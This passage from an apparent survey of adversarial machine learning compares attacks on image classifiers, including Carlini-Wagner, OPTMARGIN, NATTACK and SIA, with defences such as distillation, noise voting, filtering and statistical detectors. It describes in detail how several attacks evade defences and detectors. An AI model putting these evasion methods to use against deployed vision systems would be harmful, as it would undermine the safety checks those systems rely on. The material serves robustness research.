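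Pan and colleagues did not compare IDATA with APA-GC or APA-SG, both from 2025. In Chen and colleagues' test, these two attacks had average error rates well above any that Pan and colleagues reported for IDATA, although they changed the photographs more. The two papers used different sets of surrogates, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the claim that IDATA transfers best overall.

An ablation tests how much pulling the image towards the runner-up class contributes. Without changes to the latent, this pull left ResNet-50 with 85.2% accuracy and ViT-B with 88.8%. Changing the latent alone, with 60 queries per point, reduced accuracy to 20.8% and 24.0%. Combining the two lowered it further, to 14.2% and 17.3%, but raised FID from 59.9 to 63.2. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the latent changes, which were guided by the target's responses. The pull was mild and active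 for only five steps. A stronger one might lower accuracy more, but it would also be more likely to change the image's true class.

Chen and colleagues also adapted an attack that uses only the target model's predicted label and moves along the decision boundary towards the original photograph. The attack became less successful with more queries, as ResNet-50's accuracy under attack rose from 37.9% at 360 queries to 45.2% at 7,200. This happened because many examples, like those of Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0, were so close to the boundary that saving them as ordinary image files restored the correct class.

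### Limits on inner activations

The D2B attack (2020) and its 2022 successor limit the activations inside a network instead of using a generative model. They set the limits by quantiles of each activation's distribution. For example, an activation at its 60th percentile that may move by 10 percentile points can take any value between its 50th and 70th percentiles. That range may be wide for one neuron and narrow for another.

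Limits on a network's activations allow large pixel changes as long as the activations stay within their usual ranges. They are weaker than a limit on the probability density of whole images, because each activation can be typical by itself while the combination never occurs in a real photograph. They also depend on which network supplies the activations.

### How far the pixels move

Chen and colleagues report average PSNR, a standard measure of pixel error. To compare the sizes of these perturbations, the table converts those averages into approximate L2 lengths for a 224 × 224 colour image. The DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner figures are converted from the medians that Brendel and colleagues measured on ResNet-50. The photographs and networks differ, so only the orders of magnitude can be compared.

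| Attack | Typical change per pixel value | Approximate L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.0003 | 0.11 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0005 | 0.18 |
| Latent-SimBA, a weak query attack | 0.060 | 23 |
| Latent-ZOsignSGD, 720 queries | 0.069 | 27 |
| DiffAttack | 0.075 | 29 |
| APA-GC | 0.088 | 34 |
| ACA | 0.126 | 49 |

The diffusion attacks change the pixels more than a hundred times as much as the two minimum-norm attacks do. Their perturbations have L2 norms similar to or larger than the norm of about 24 produced by changing every value by 16/255. A comparison of their transfer rates with those of DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0 is therefore weak evidence of which method finds better directions.

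Scaling DeepFool's perturbation up to the length of a diffusion attack's would not make the comparison fair either, because much of the pixel change in a diffusion attack may have nothing to do with fooling the classifier. Latent-SimBA alters one latent value at a time and left the target classifiers with 79.6% accuracy, yet its perturbation has an L2 length of about 23. Most of that probably comes from compressing the photograph and regenerating it. A useful control would pass each photograph through the diffusion model without an attack, then measure the pixel distance and the classifier's accuracy.

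### Whether the image still shows its class

Many of the realism measures in these papers would not detect a change of class. FID compares sets of images, so a set in which every cat had become a realistic dog and every dog a realistic cat could score well. NIQE and BRISQUE, which Chen and colleagues also report, measure how far a single image departs from the usual statistics of natural photographs, without comparing it to the original. LPIPS does compare the two images, but a low value only means that their features are similar overall, and a small change to the part that identifies the class might have little effect on it. IDATA minimises LPIPS during the attack, which partly explains its low LPIPS.

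*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* shows how much an automatic measure can disagree with people. It uses both a user study and CLIP, a network that measures similarity of content, to compare each altered image with the original. Each score has a maximum of 1.

| Attack | User study | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|
| NCF | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| ACA | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| DiffAttack | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Single-image version | 0.80 | 0.86 |
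| Concept version, cautious selection | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Concept version, aggressive selection | 0.88 | 0.80 |

NCF scored lowest in the user study and highest on CLIP. The paper says both concept versions outperform the other methods on its similarity and quality measures, but this is not true for CLIP. A lower CLIP score is understandable when the pose and background change, so the user study is the more relevant test. The aggressive selection, which picks the samples with the highest probability for the target class, transferred better than the cautious one but preserved the concept less well.

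Neither Pan and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues asked people to classify the altered photographs. Both use the original class name as a prompt, which should help preserve the class but can't guarantee it. The risk of changing the class is greatest with Chen and colleagues' rival-class guidance, which they acknowledge can introduce features of the other class. In their two-dimensional demonstration with three known classes, this guidance fooled the target on all 100 samples, compared with 10 for the query attack alone. The target was trained on samples of those classes, so some of the points that crossed its boundary had probably become more typical of another class.

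Only in Zhang and colleagues' MNIST test did annotators name the class of each altered image. In their ImageNet test, people were asked which photograph a computer had changed. Their answers don't show whether the class stayed the same, because a photograph with an obvious colour shift still shows the same animal, and a convincing picture of a different animal might not look altered. An ImageNet study could check this by having people label every altered photograph and counting a success only when they choose the original class and the target model does not.

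## Experiments on defended classifiers

Apart from adversarial training, a defender can hide the gradients an attacker needs or alter the input before the classifier labels it. The Carlini-Wagner attack became well known for defeating defensive distillation, which hides gradients. But the attack's examples at κ = 0, like DeepFool's, often fail when a defence adds a little noise to the image.

### Defensive distillation

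Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2015. It trains two networks with a softmax that divides every logit by a temperature T:

p_i = exp(f_i / T) / Σ exp(f_j / T).

The defender trains one network on the ordinary labels, then trains a second to reproduce the first network's probabilities, using a high temperature, such as 100, for both. The defender keeps only the second network and sets its temperature back to 1.

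This procedure inflates the logits. With two classes, an ordinary network needs a logit margin of 5 to give the correct class a probability of 99.3%. A network trained at T = 100 needs a margin of 500, which remains when the temperature returns to 1. The softmax gradient rounds to zero well below that margin, so attacks that follow the probabilities have no direction to move in.

Carlini-Wagner avoids the problem because its penalty uses the logits. Larger logits only change the weight c that the attack needs. In the earlier linear example, c had to be at least 0.375 to reach the fox boundary. Multiplying every logit by 100 does not move that boundary, but it lowers the required c to 0.00375, which a binary search can find. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018) note in *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training* that the attack succeeded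 100% of the time in white-box tests on distilled networks.

Other attacks could have worked too. Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax restores the gradient without changing any labels, and DeepFool is unaffected if it uses logits. The advantage of the logit margin is that the attacker doesn't have to notice the scaling first.

### Small changes that undo an attack

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, measured how far Carlini-Wagner examples generated with κ = 0 are from a decision boundary. From each image, they searched in at least 1,000 random directions for the nearest boundary. Around Carlini-Wagner examples, most directions led back to the original class within a short distance.

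Cao and Gong proposed region-based voting in 2017. It samples points from a small cube around the input, classifies each one and returns the most common label. Tests by He and colleagues used 100 samples and let each pixel value change by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 0, voting raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 95% on MNIST and from 0% to 71% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy stayed at 99% on MNIST and fell from 96% to 93% on CIFAR-10.

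Being near the boundary doesn't fully explain these recoveries. If the boundary were flat, a random change would cross it only about half the time. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) make this point in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* and report higher recovery rates in many of their tests. They added random noise of a fixed L2 length to 25 copies of each adversarial example and took the majority label. The table shows how often this restored the original label.

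| Dataset and attack | Length of the attack's perturbation | Noise of length 0.1 | Noise of length 1 | Noise of length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DeepFool | 1.80 | 54.2% | 57.6% | 53.1% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 1.40 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 0.20 | 45.7% | 69.6% | 14.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.16 | 78.8% | 81.8% | 14.9% |
| ImageNet, DeepFool | 0.15 | 72.2% | 97.3% | 92.1% |
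| ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 0.15 | 34.9% | 88.6% | 92.1% |

Recovery rates far above 50% suggest that the misclassified region is a narrow bulge with the original class on most sides. The defender has to choose the right amount of noise. On CIFAR-10, noise of length 10 damages the image so much that recovery falls close to the 10% expected from guessing.

Other defences change the image's layout, and *Enhancing Transformation-Based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier* (Kou, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes two of them. Random resizing and padding gives the image a random size and fills the remaining space with zeros. Pixel deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with others from nearby and then removes noise. A defender can apply either one many times and take a vote over the classifier's predictions.

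These changes also harm clean images. Kou and colleagues tested pixel deflection on handwritten 8s, using clean images that the network labelled correctly and FGSM examples that it mislabelled. Voting across altered copies of each image restored the correct label for 24% of the adversarial images but kept it for only 78% of the clean ones. They then replaced the vote with a small classifier that uses how the network's probabilities vary across the copies. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points on clean images and 3.6 on adversarial ones.

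Simple filters are less reliable against Carlini-Wagner. Morimoto and colleagues cite an earlier study in which JPEG compression restored 40% of the original labels on CIFAR-10 and none on MNIST. Gaussian blur restored 28% on CIFAR-10 and 39% on MNIST.

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, combine noise with a bilateral filter, which smooths the image but preserves edges by averaging each pixel with neighbours of similar colour. They argue that noise works when the misclassified region is thin, because a random shift moves the input out of it, and that filtering works when the region lies far from natural images, because it pulls the input back towards them. An attack that defeats both would need a thick misclassified region close to the original image.

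The experiments used CIFAR-10 and EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, with the same noise and filters in training and testing. The table gives the network's accuracy. APGD is one of the PGD versions in AutoAttack, and EoT-PGD ("expectation over transformation") averages gradients over several draws of the noise.

| Defence | Clean images | Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | APGD, L-infinity | EoT-PGD |
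|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Ten filters | 69.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 43.0% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then ten filters | 67.9% | 47.2% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Noise, then fifty filters at test time | 67.4% | 56.6% | 47.3% | 30.8% |
| Fast adversarial training | 71.0% | 20.9% | 48.1% | 40.3% |

Filtering alone didn't help against Carlini-Wagner, probably because the attack can compute gradients through a fixed filter and account for its effect. It can't do the same for noise that changes with every run. Adding the filters to the noise improved accuracy by more than the two separate gains combined, but this extra benefit disappeared on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

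The Carlini-Wagner figures probably overstate the robustness of all these models. Stalder and colleagues ran the attack for only 50 steps with a fixed c, and it left the adversarially trained network with 20.9% accuracy. In tests by He and colleagues, the attack searched over c and fooled a different adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on every image. Stalder and colleagues did not test DeepFool.

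### Recovering the label with a second attack

Morimoto and colleagues' own defence attacks the adversarial example again. It assumes that a detector has already flagged the input and then takes three steps:

1. Compute the gradient that lowers the model's confidence in the current, wrong label.
2. Move the image in that direction until the label changes.
3. Return the new label as the original one.

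The defence doesn't require the original image or its class. It works if crossing the nearest boundary in the chosen direction returns the example to its original class, which depends on how the first attack produced the example. The table shows the share of original labels recovered when the second attack was FGSM with a gradually increasing step. LocalSearch is a black-box attack that changes a few pixels at a time.

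| First attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| DeepFool | 97.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| FGSM, untargeted | 99.9% | 99.2% | 92.6% |
| LocalSearch | 93.8% | 91.1% | 98.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner, towards the fifth-ranked class | 94.8% | 87.7% | 83.3% |
| FGSM, towards the fifth-ranked class | 17.2% | 12.2% | 15.6% |

Minimum-norm examples are easy to reverse because they lie very close to the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the average Carlini-Wagner perturbation had an L2 length of 0.157, and the second attack changed the label by moving the image only 0.003. On MNIST, the second attack moved DeepFool examples 0.21 on average, about 140 times as far as Carlini-Wagner examples. DeepFool's last step apparently carried many digits well past the boundary, which would also explain why noise voting recovered so few of them.

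Targeted attacks are harder to reverse because other classes can lie between the chosen class and the original one, and the second attack then ends in one of them and returns another wrong label. Targeted FGSM takes one large step in a straight line. Its examples on CIFAR-10 were on average 9.2 away from the originals, compared with 0.27 for Carlini-Wagner with a target class of the same rank.

Morimoto and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the second attack. Such an attacker could look for an example whose nearest boundary leads to a third class. The targeted results show that these examples exist, and the Carlini-Wagner row suggests that some of them need only a modest increase in length. The defence also depends heavily on the detector, because a clean image that it flags by mistake loses its correct label.

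### Moving further past the boundary

Raising κ gives an example more room, just as it helps an example transfer. OPTMARGIN, the attack by He and colleagues, asks for that room directly. It extends the Carlini-Wagner objective so that the label must be wrong at 20 points instead of one:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σ max(m(x′ + v_i), 0),

where m is the logit margin. Nineteen of the offsets v_i are random vectors at right angles to one another, and the last is zero, so the example itself must also fool the network. Each term is the Carlini-Wagner penalty at κ = 0. No point has to be deep in the wrong class, but the misclassified region has to be wide.

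The table compares perturbation sizes on ordinary networks, converted from He and colleagues' root-mean-square distances to L2 lengths on the 0–1 pixel scale. It also gives the networks' accuracy under region-based voting.

| Attack | Length, MNIST | Accuracy with voting, MNIST | Length, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy with voting, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 2.05 | 95% | 0.18 | 71% |
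| OPTMARGIN | 4.42 | 1% | 0.25 | 5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 40 | 5.99 | Not tested | 0.62 | Not tested |

OPTMARGIN's perturbations were 2.2 times as long as those of Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0 on MNIST and 1.4 times as long on CIFAR-10. Raising κ to 40 made Carlini-Wagner's perturbations 2.9 times as long on MNIST and 3.5 times as long on CIFAR-10. The increase was much larger on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where Carlini-Wagner's average perturbation length was 0.83 at κ = 0 and 8.1 at κ = 40, compared with 0.89 for OPTMARGIN. The high-confidence attack (κ = 40) also failed on 27% of the images on that network.

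The small increase in distortion on CIFAR-10 makes sense because a random vector in 3,072 dimensions hardly moves the image along any one direction. OPTMARGIN's offsets have a length of 1.74, but each shifts the image by only about 1.74/√3072 = 0.03 towards or away from a flat boundary. The same calculation gives 0.3 for MNIST, far less than the 2.4 that OPTMARGIN added, so the boundary around MNIST examples is probably more curved.

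He and colleagues left κ = 40 out of the voting test because its distortion was large and it failed on adversarially trained networks. They note that intermediate values of κ would need less distortion but would be less robust. Their results therefore show that OPTMARGIN defeats voting with little distortion, but not that it needs less distortion than the best choice of κ.

An attacker can also lengthen the Carlini-Wagner perturbation without changing its direction. Cao and Gong tried this against their own defence. Their best results were 63% success on MNIST, after doubling the length, and 85% on CIFAR-10, after multiplying an L-infinity perturbation by 2.8. Those attacks were targeted, so their success rates are not directly comparable with OPTMARGIN's untargeted rates of 99% and 95%.

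OPTMARGIN evaluates the network at 20 points in every step, and its slowest runs took about eight minutes per image. The defender needs more network evaluations each time it classifies an input, because voting classifies 100 copies of it.

### NATTACK

Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, also look for a region of adversarial examples, but without using gradients. Their attack learns the centre μ of a normal distribution and solves

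minimise E[max(m(x′), 0)], where x′ = Π[½(tanh(z) + 1)] and z ~ N(μ, σ²).

Here Π limits the perturbation to the budget. Li and colleagues write the penalty with log probabilities, but the difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits, so this is again the Carlini-Wagner penalty at κ = 0. The average can reach zero only if practically every sample fools the classifier.

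For a photograph, z is a smaller image that the attack enlarges before applying tanh. In each round, NATTACK does the following:

1. Draw 300 values of z around μ and turn each one into an altered image within the budget.
2. Ask the classifier for its probabilities and calculate each image's penalty.
3. Subtract the mean penalty and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Move μ towards the draws with low penalties and away from those with high ones.

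The attack learns a distribution over up to 600 rounds, then samples from it until an image fools the classifier. With the default settings this can take 180,000 queries, so the method is better suited to researchers testing a defence than to an attacker whom a service might block.

Like other attacks that learn a distribution of perturbations, NATTACK uses no information about which images are common. It is therefore not distribution-aware, despite the word "distributions" in the paper's full title.

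Li and colleagues tested 13 defended models, nine on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet, using the perturbation budgets from the defences' papers. The table compares NATTACK with BPDA, a white-box gradient attack that researchers adapt to each defence, and QL, an earlier query attack.

| Defence | BPDA | QL | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 46.9% | 40.3% | 47.9% |
| Adversarial training with random weights | 48.3% | – | 75.3% |
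| Thermometer encoding of pixels, with adversarial training | 76.1% | 42.3% | 91.2% |
| Training against a generator network | 48.9% | 53.7% | 98.3% |
| Random removal of activations | 100.0% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| Denoising network | 100.0% | – | 95.5% |
| Random resizing and padding | 100.0% | 45.9% | 96.5% |
| Input transformations | 100.0% | 66.5% | 100.0% |
| Pixel deflection | 97.0% | 8.5% | 100.0% |

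NATTACK succeeded on every image for six of the 13 defences and on more than 90% for another five. Adversarial training was the most effective defence. NATTACK succeeded on 47.9% of the images that the adversarially trained network first labelled correctly, which reduced the network's accuracy to about 45.5%, almost the same as the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported under PGD.

The comparison with BPDA depends on how well BPDA is adapted to each defence. Against the network trained with a generator, BPDA had a success rate of only 48.9%. NATTACK found adversarial examples within the same budget for nearly all the images, so BPDA must have missed about half of them. BPDA did better against the denoising network and random resizing.

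An ablation also raises doubts about how much NATTACK gains from learning a distribution. Li and colleagues modified QL one step at a time and tested it against the network defended by thermometer encoding and adversarial training. Applying the budget inside the objective raised QL's success rate from 42.3% to 54.7%. Adding the tanh transformation raised it to 83.3%, and standardising the penalties raised it to 90.9%, close to NATTACK's 91.2%. Much of the improvement therefore came from details that make the search more stable.

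### Adaptive evaluation

A low success rate is evidence of robustness only if the attack was adaptive, meaning that its designer took the defence into account. Otherwise, the attack may have failed because it was weak. A successful attack proves that the defence failed on that image, whether or not the attacker knew about the defence. Rankings of attacks should also be based on adaptive versions, since an attack that ignores a defence may score poorly for a reason its user could easily fix.

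Two techniques deal with the most common obstacles. If part of a defence has no useful gradient, BPDA runs that part normally but uses a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker can average over its randomness, as EoT-PGD does.

The choice of attack can greatly change how strong a defence looks. Against random resizing, ZOO, an older query attack, succeeded on only 6.7% of images in Li and colleagues' tests, while BPDA succeeded on all of them. Region-based voting also looked strong until He and colleagues built the voting into the objective of OPTMARGIN, an adaptive attack that clearly broke the defence.

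NATTACK uses one algorithm for every defence and adapts only by querying the whole defended system. Its high success rates against some defences still prove that those defences fail, as does Carlini-Wagner's success for distillation. NATTACK's 47.9% success rate against adversarial training is weaker evidence that this defence is robust, although PGD gives nearly the same result.

The high recovery rates for noise voting, JPEG compression, blur and the second attack come from examples that the attacker made without considering the defence. They are good evidence that DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples are fragile, but little evidence that the defended classifier is secure.

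Stalder and colleagues did run adaptive attacks, and their defence performed less well against them. With noise and fifty filters, EfficientNet-B0 kept 47.3% accuracy under APGD but only 30.8% under EoT-PGD, below the 40.3% for fast adversarial training. EoT-PGD averaged over only two draws of the noise per step, so using more draws might lower the accuracy further.

Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack for their own defence, called TABPDA. It leaves out the noise and computes gradients through the filters alone, on the reasoning that the noise averages to zero. This is only an approximation. A bilateral filter's weights depend on the pixel values, so filtering noisy images and averaging the results doesn't give the same image as filtering the clean one. The defence still improved accuracy under TABPDA, but its especially large advantage at big perturbation sizes disappeared. They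 take this as a sign that part of that advantage came from hidden gradients.

Their largest model combines the noise and filters with adversarial training. Under standard AutoAttack it reached 74.3% accuracy, compared with 73.7% for the best earlier model without post-processing, and it used about 35% as much training computation. Under the EoT version of AutoAttack, which suits a random defence better, its accuracy fell to 73.0%, so it still saves computation but is no longer more robust than the earlier model.

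## Experiments on detectors of adversarial inputs

A detector is designed to reject adversarial inputs rather than label them correctly. Many detectors are based on the assumption that adversarial inputs lie outside the data distribution, so a statistical test can distinguish them from natural inputs. A distribution-aware attack can include passing such a test in its objective, which DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner do not.

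### The maximum mean discrepancy test

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan et al., 2017) argues that adversarial inputs must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. For example, if a classifier mislabels 5% of natural images and an attack fools it on 99% without changing any correct label, the total variation distance between natural and adversarial images is at least 0.94, the difference between the two error rates. But a defender can't tell whether the classifier is wrong about an image without knowing the correct label. A practical detector has to find some other difference, which the attacker may be able to remove.

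Grosse and colleagues looked for a difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which compares two sets of inputs. It uses a kernel, a similarity score that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B.

A permutation test then checks whether the result could be due to chance:

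1. Compute the MMD between a set of natural inputs and the suspicious set.
2. Pool the two sets, shuffle them and split them into two new sets of the same sizes.
3. Compute the MMD between the new sets, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Flag the suspicious set if its MMD is higher than 95% of the shuffled values.

This rule wrongly flags about 5% of natural sets. In a small example, the natural set is {0, 1}, the suspicious set is {2, 3}, and two inputs at distance d have similarity exp(−d²/2). The average similarity is 0.61 within each set and 0.22 between them, so MMD² is 0.77. The other two ways to split the four numbers into pairs give −0.12 and −0.64. The estimate can be negative because it leaves out each input's similarity to itself. The original split scores highest, but a random split would match it one time in three, so the test needs larger sets.

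On MNIST, Grosse and colleagues' test needed 50 images to detect FGSM reliably at an L-infinity size of 0.275, and 100 to detect JSMA, which changes a few pixels strongly. On Android malware and medical data, 10 to 50 inputs were enough. Even with 500 images, the test failed to detect a decision-tree attack that changed one pixel on average.

The MMD can also be high without an attack. Mirroring ordinary digits raised it from 0.105 to 0.306, slightly more than FGSM did with a perturbation size of 0.07.

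### The same test on Carlini-Wagner examples

Carlini and Wagner replied in 2017 by running the MMD test on targeted examples from their own attack. The test showed no significant difference with 100 MNIST images or with all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

The Carlini-Wagner perturbations were smaller, which probably explains part of the change. FGSM at 0.275 can move an MNIST image by an L2 distance of up to 7.7, while Carlini-Wagner moves it by about 2 on average. But FGSM at 0.07 can move it by at most 2 and still nearly tripled the MMD. FGSM changes pixels by equal amounts across the whole image, which may leave a more regular pattern than Carlini-Wagner does.

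The study tested ten detectors from seven papers, including the MMD test. Carlini and Wagner first attacked each classifier as if they didn't know about the detector, then designed a loss to fool the classifier and detector together. The table gives results for four of the detectors.

| What the detector uses | Dataset | Carlini-Wagner examples detected when the attacker ignores the detector | Average L2 length, before and after targeting the detector |
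|---|---|---|---|
| An extra output class for adversarial inputs | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 and 2.26 |
| A separate network that sees the image | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 and 2.31 |
| A separate network that sees inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 and 0.227 |
| The density of the last hidden layer's features | MNIST | Effective, but no rate given | 2.05 and 3.81 |

An attacker who knew about the detectors could evade all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

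In these experiments, detectability depended on both the attack and the dataset. The network that takes inner layers as input detected 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples but did much worse on Carlini-Wagner examples, even though these were not built to evade it. One detector worked on MNIST because natural digits have blank borders and attacks usually put faint marks there. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such borders, it found no difference between natural and adversarial images.

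The density detector failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of Carlini-Wagner examples had a higher estimated density than the original images. The attack therefore made most images look more typical, at least in the features this detector used, even though its objective has no distribution term.

### Checking both noise and the nearest boundary

A detector can use noise to expose examples made at κ = 0, but the attacker can respond by going further past the boundary. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, try to prevent that response by making two kinds of check on each image:

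- Noise check: add random noise, and reject the image if the classifier's probabilities change too much.
- Boundary check: run a gradient attack on the image, and reject it if the label takes too many steps to change.

Natural images usually pass both tests. A gradient attack quickly finds one of the few directions in which the decision boundary is close, while random noise almost never does, because it barely moves the image along any one direction.

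An ordinary boundary attack stops where noise can easily restore the original label, so its examples tend to fail the noise check. Moving them deeper into the wrong class helps them pass this check, but a gradient attack then needs more steps to move them to another class. Yu and colleagues saw this when they optimised examples to resist noise. After about 100 optimisation steps, the examples' response to noise began to overlap with that of natural images, and the number of steps needed to reach another class began to rise.

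An adversarial example could geometrically pass both checks. If the decision boundary is flat, the example could lie as far beyond it as the original image lay in front of it, and would then appear as normal as the original on both checks. Yu and colleagues' claim that this is hard in practice is a hypothesis about the shape of the misclassified regions.

The detector was tested on ImageNet with attacks on the classifier and all the checks together, using a large L-infinity budget of 0.1. The table shows detection rates for PGD at three optimiser step sizes, at a 10% false-alarm rate.

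| Check | Step size 0.01 | Step size 0.03 | Step size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 32.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% |
| Steps to a chosen class alone | 12.0% | 48.3% | 61.6% |
| Full detector | 26.9% | 26.4% | 37.8% |

The attacker could do well on either check but not on both at once. Even so, the detector performed far worse than it did against an attacker who ignored it. Against that simpler attacker, it caught 91.5% of PGD examples at the same budget and false-alarm rate. For examples made with the Carlini-Wagner margin loss, detection fell from 67.8% to 48.2% in the worst case. On CIFAR-10, the worst-case detection rate was 18.7%. Yu and colleagues suggest using the detector only where natural images are robust to noise and close to a decision boundary, conditions that CIFAR-10 meets less well.

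Even these rates may be too high, because they come from the designers' own attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

### Matching the logits of natural images

*Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) gives the most direct comparison between the Carlini-Wagner loss and a distribution-aware one. The detector it attacks adds noise to an image, measures how the logits change, and flags the image if another class gains more than it would for a natural image.

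The logit mimicry attack makes an altered image's logits resemble the average logits of natural images in the target class, both with and without noise. It uses only these averages and doesn't model the natural images themselves. All the attacks ran on CIFAR-10 for 50 steps with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and each fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate.

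| Noise level used by the detector | Carlini-Wagner loss, κ = 50 | Carlini-Wagner loss, averaged over noise | Logit mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

Carlini-Wagner examples remained detectable even at high confidence. At κ = 50 they should lie well past the boundary, but noise still shifted their logits towards the true class in a way not seen with natural images. Optimising over noisy copies only partly helped the attack evade detection. Since the budget and number of steps were the same, the difference must come mainly from the loss.

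Training a new detector on mimicry examples raised the detection rate to 62.7%, but an attack aimed at that detector brought it back to 1.7%. After repeated rounds of attack and retraining, the detection rate was 2.9%.

### The Statistical Indistinguishability Attack

A detector that tests a whole batch of images has more evidence than one that tests each image alone. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the failure of the original MMD test and attributed it partly to an untuned kernel that compared raw pixels. Their version, SAMMD, compares features from the classifier's second-to-last layer and tunes the kernel on part of the data. It also replaces the shuffling step, which can cause too many false alarms when adversarial images depend on one another, for example when several come from one photograph.

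With sets of 500 images and a perturbation budget of 8/255, SAMMD detected adversarial sets more often than the earlier tests did across six attacks, including Carlini-Wagner. The original test had missed a real difference between the natural and adversarial sets. Gao and colleagues also attacked the classifier and a simplified version of their test together. These images did not evade SAMMD, and only 61% fooled the classifier.

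Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) defeated SAMMD with the Statistical Indistinguishability Attack (SIA) in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*. SIA optimizes a batch of altered images both to be misclassified and to resemble a batch of natural images with the same predicted labels, as measured by MMD in every layer of the network. Each image keeps its own L-infinity limit of 0.03, so in the terms used here SIA is an in-distribution attack applied to a batch, despite the word "distributional" in the paper's title.

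To evade detection, the attack has to cover all the layers. When Kaya and colleagues matched only the features that SAMMD uses, SAMMD failed to detect the attack, but tests on most earlier layers still flagged 80% to 100% of sets of 100 images.

In tests before SIA, SAMMD detected every set of 30 PGD, 40 DDN or 50 SLIDE examples. SLIDE is an attack that limits the sum of the pixel changes. The table shows the results for SIA. "Best single layer" is the highest detection rate among MMD tests on individual layers.

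| Dataset and network | Attack success | SAMMD, 100 images | SAMMD, 300 images | Best single layer, 300 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 97% | 0% | 6% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 94% | 0% | 28% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 100% | 0% | 1% | 9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 100% | 0% | 2% | 6% |

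Most of these rates are close to the 5% false-alarm rate allowed by the tests. SIA also evaded a test that trains a classifier to separate the two sets, so its success was not due only to a weakness specific to MMD.

The adversarial images still differed from natural ones, however. ResNet-50 mislabels about 6% of natural CIFAR-10 images, so by the earlier calculation a batch that fools it 97% of the time must be roughly 0.9 away from the natural distribution, provided the correct labels haven't changed. SIA makes this difference very hard to find in the network's own features, but a defender with enough examples can still find some of it. SAMMD reached 78% detection with 1,000 images for tuning and another 1,000 for testing.

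SIA was also effective against detectors that examine one image at a time. Kaya and colleagues set each detector to catch 95% of adversarial images and measured the share of natural images it flagged by mistake. For a detector based on feature density, this false alarm rate rose from 40% with PGD to 95% with SIA, which is no better than guessing. For three other detectors, it rose from 34% to 92%, from 56% to 88%, and from 83% to 90%.

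### What evading a detector costs

Giving more weight to resemblance makes SIA harder to detect but less likely to fool the classifier. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, SIA with a low weight had 100% success, and SAMMD flagged 20% of 300-image sets. A very high weight reduced detection to 0.3% and success to 58%. The setting in the table lies between these two. SIA took 10 minutes to make 1,000 images, compared with 1.5 minutes for PGD, mainly because it ran for four times as many steps.

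It is less clear whether SIA needs larger perturbations to evade detection. Kaya and colleagues gave PGD, DDN and SLIDE the smallest budget at which each reached almost 100% success, but ran SIA at 0.03, so SIA's perturbations may have been larger. The fairest comparison used an adversarially trained network, on which PGD and SIA both had 42% success at a budget of 0.03. SAMMD flagged every 300-image set from PGD but only 37% of those from SIA, so a larger budget can't explain SIA's advantage there.

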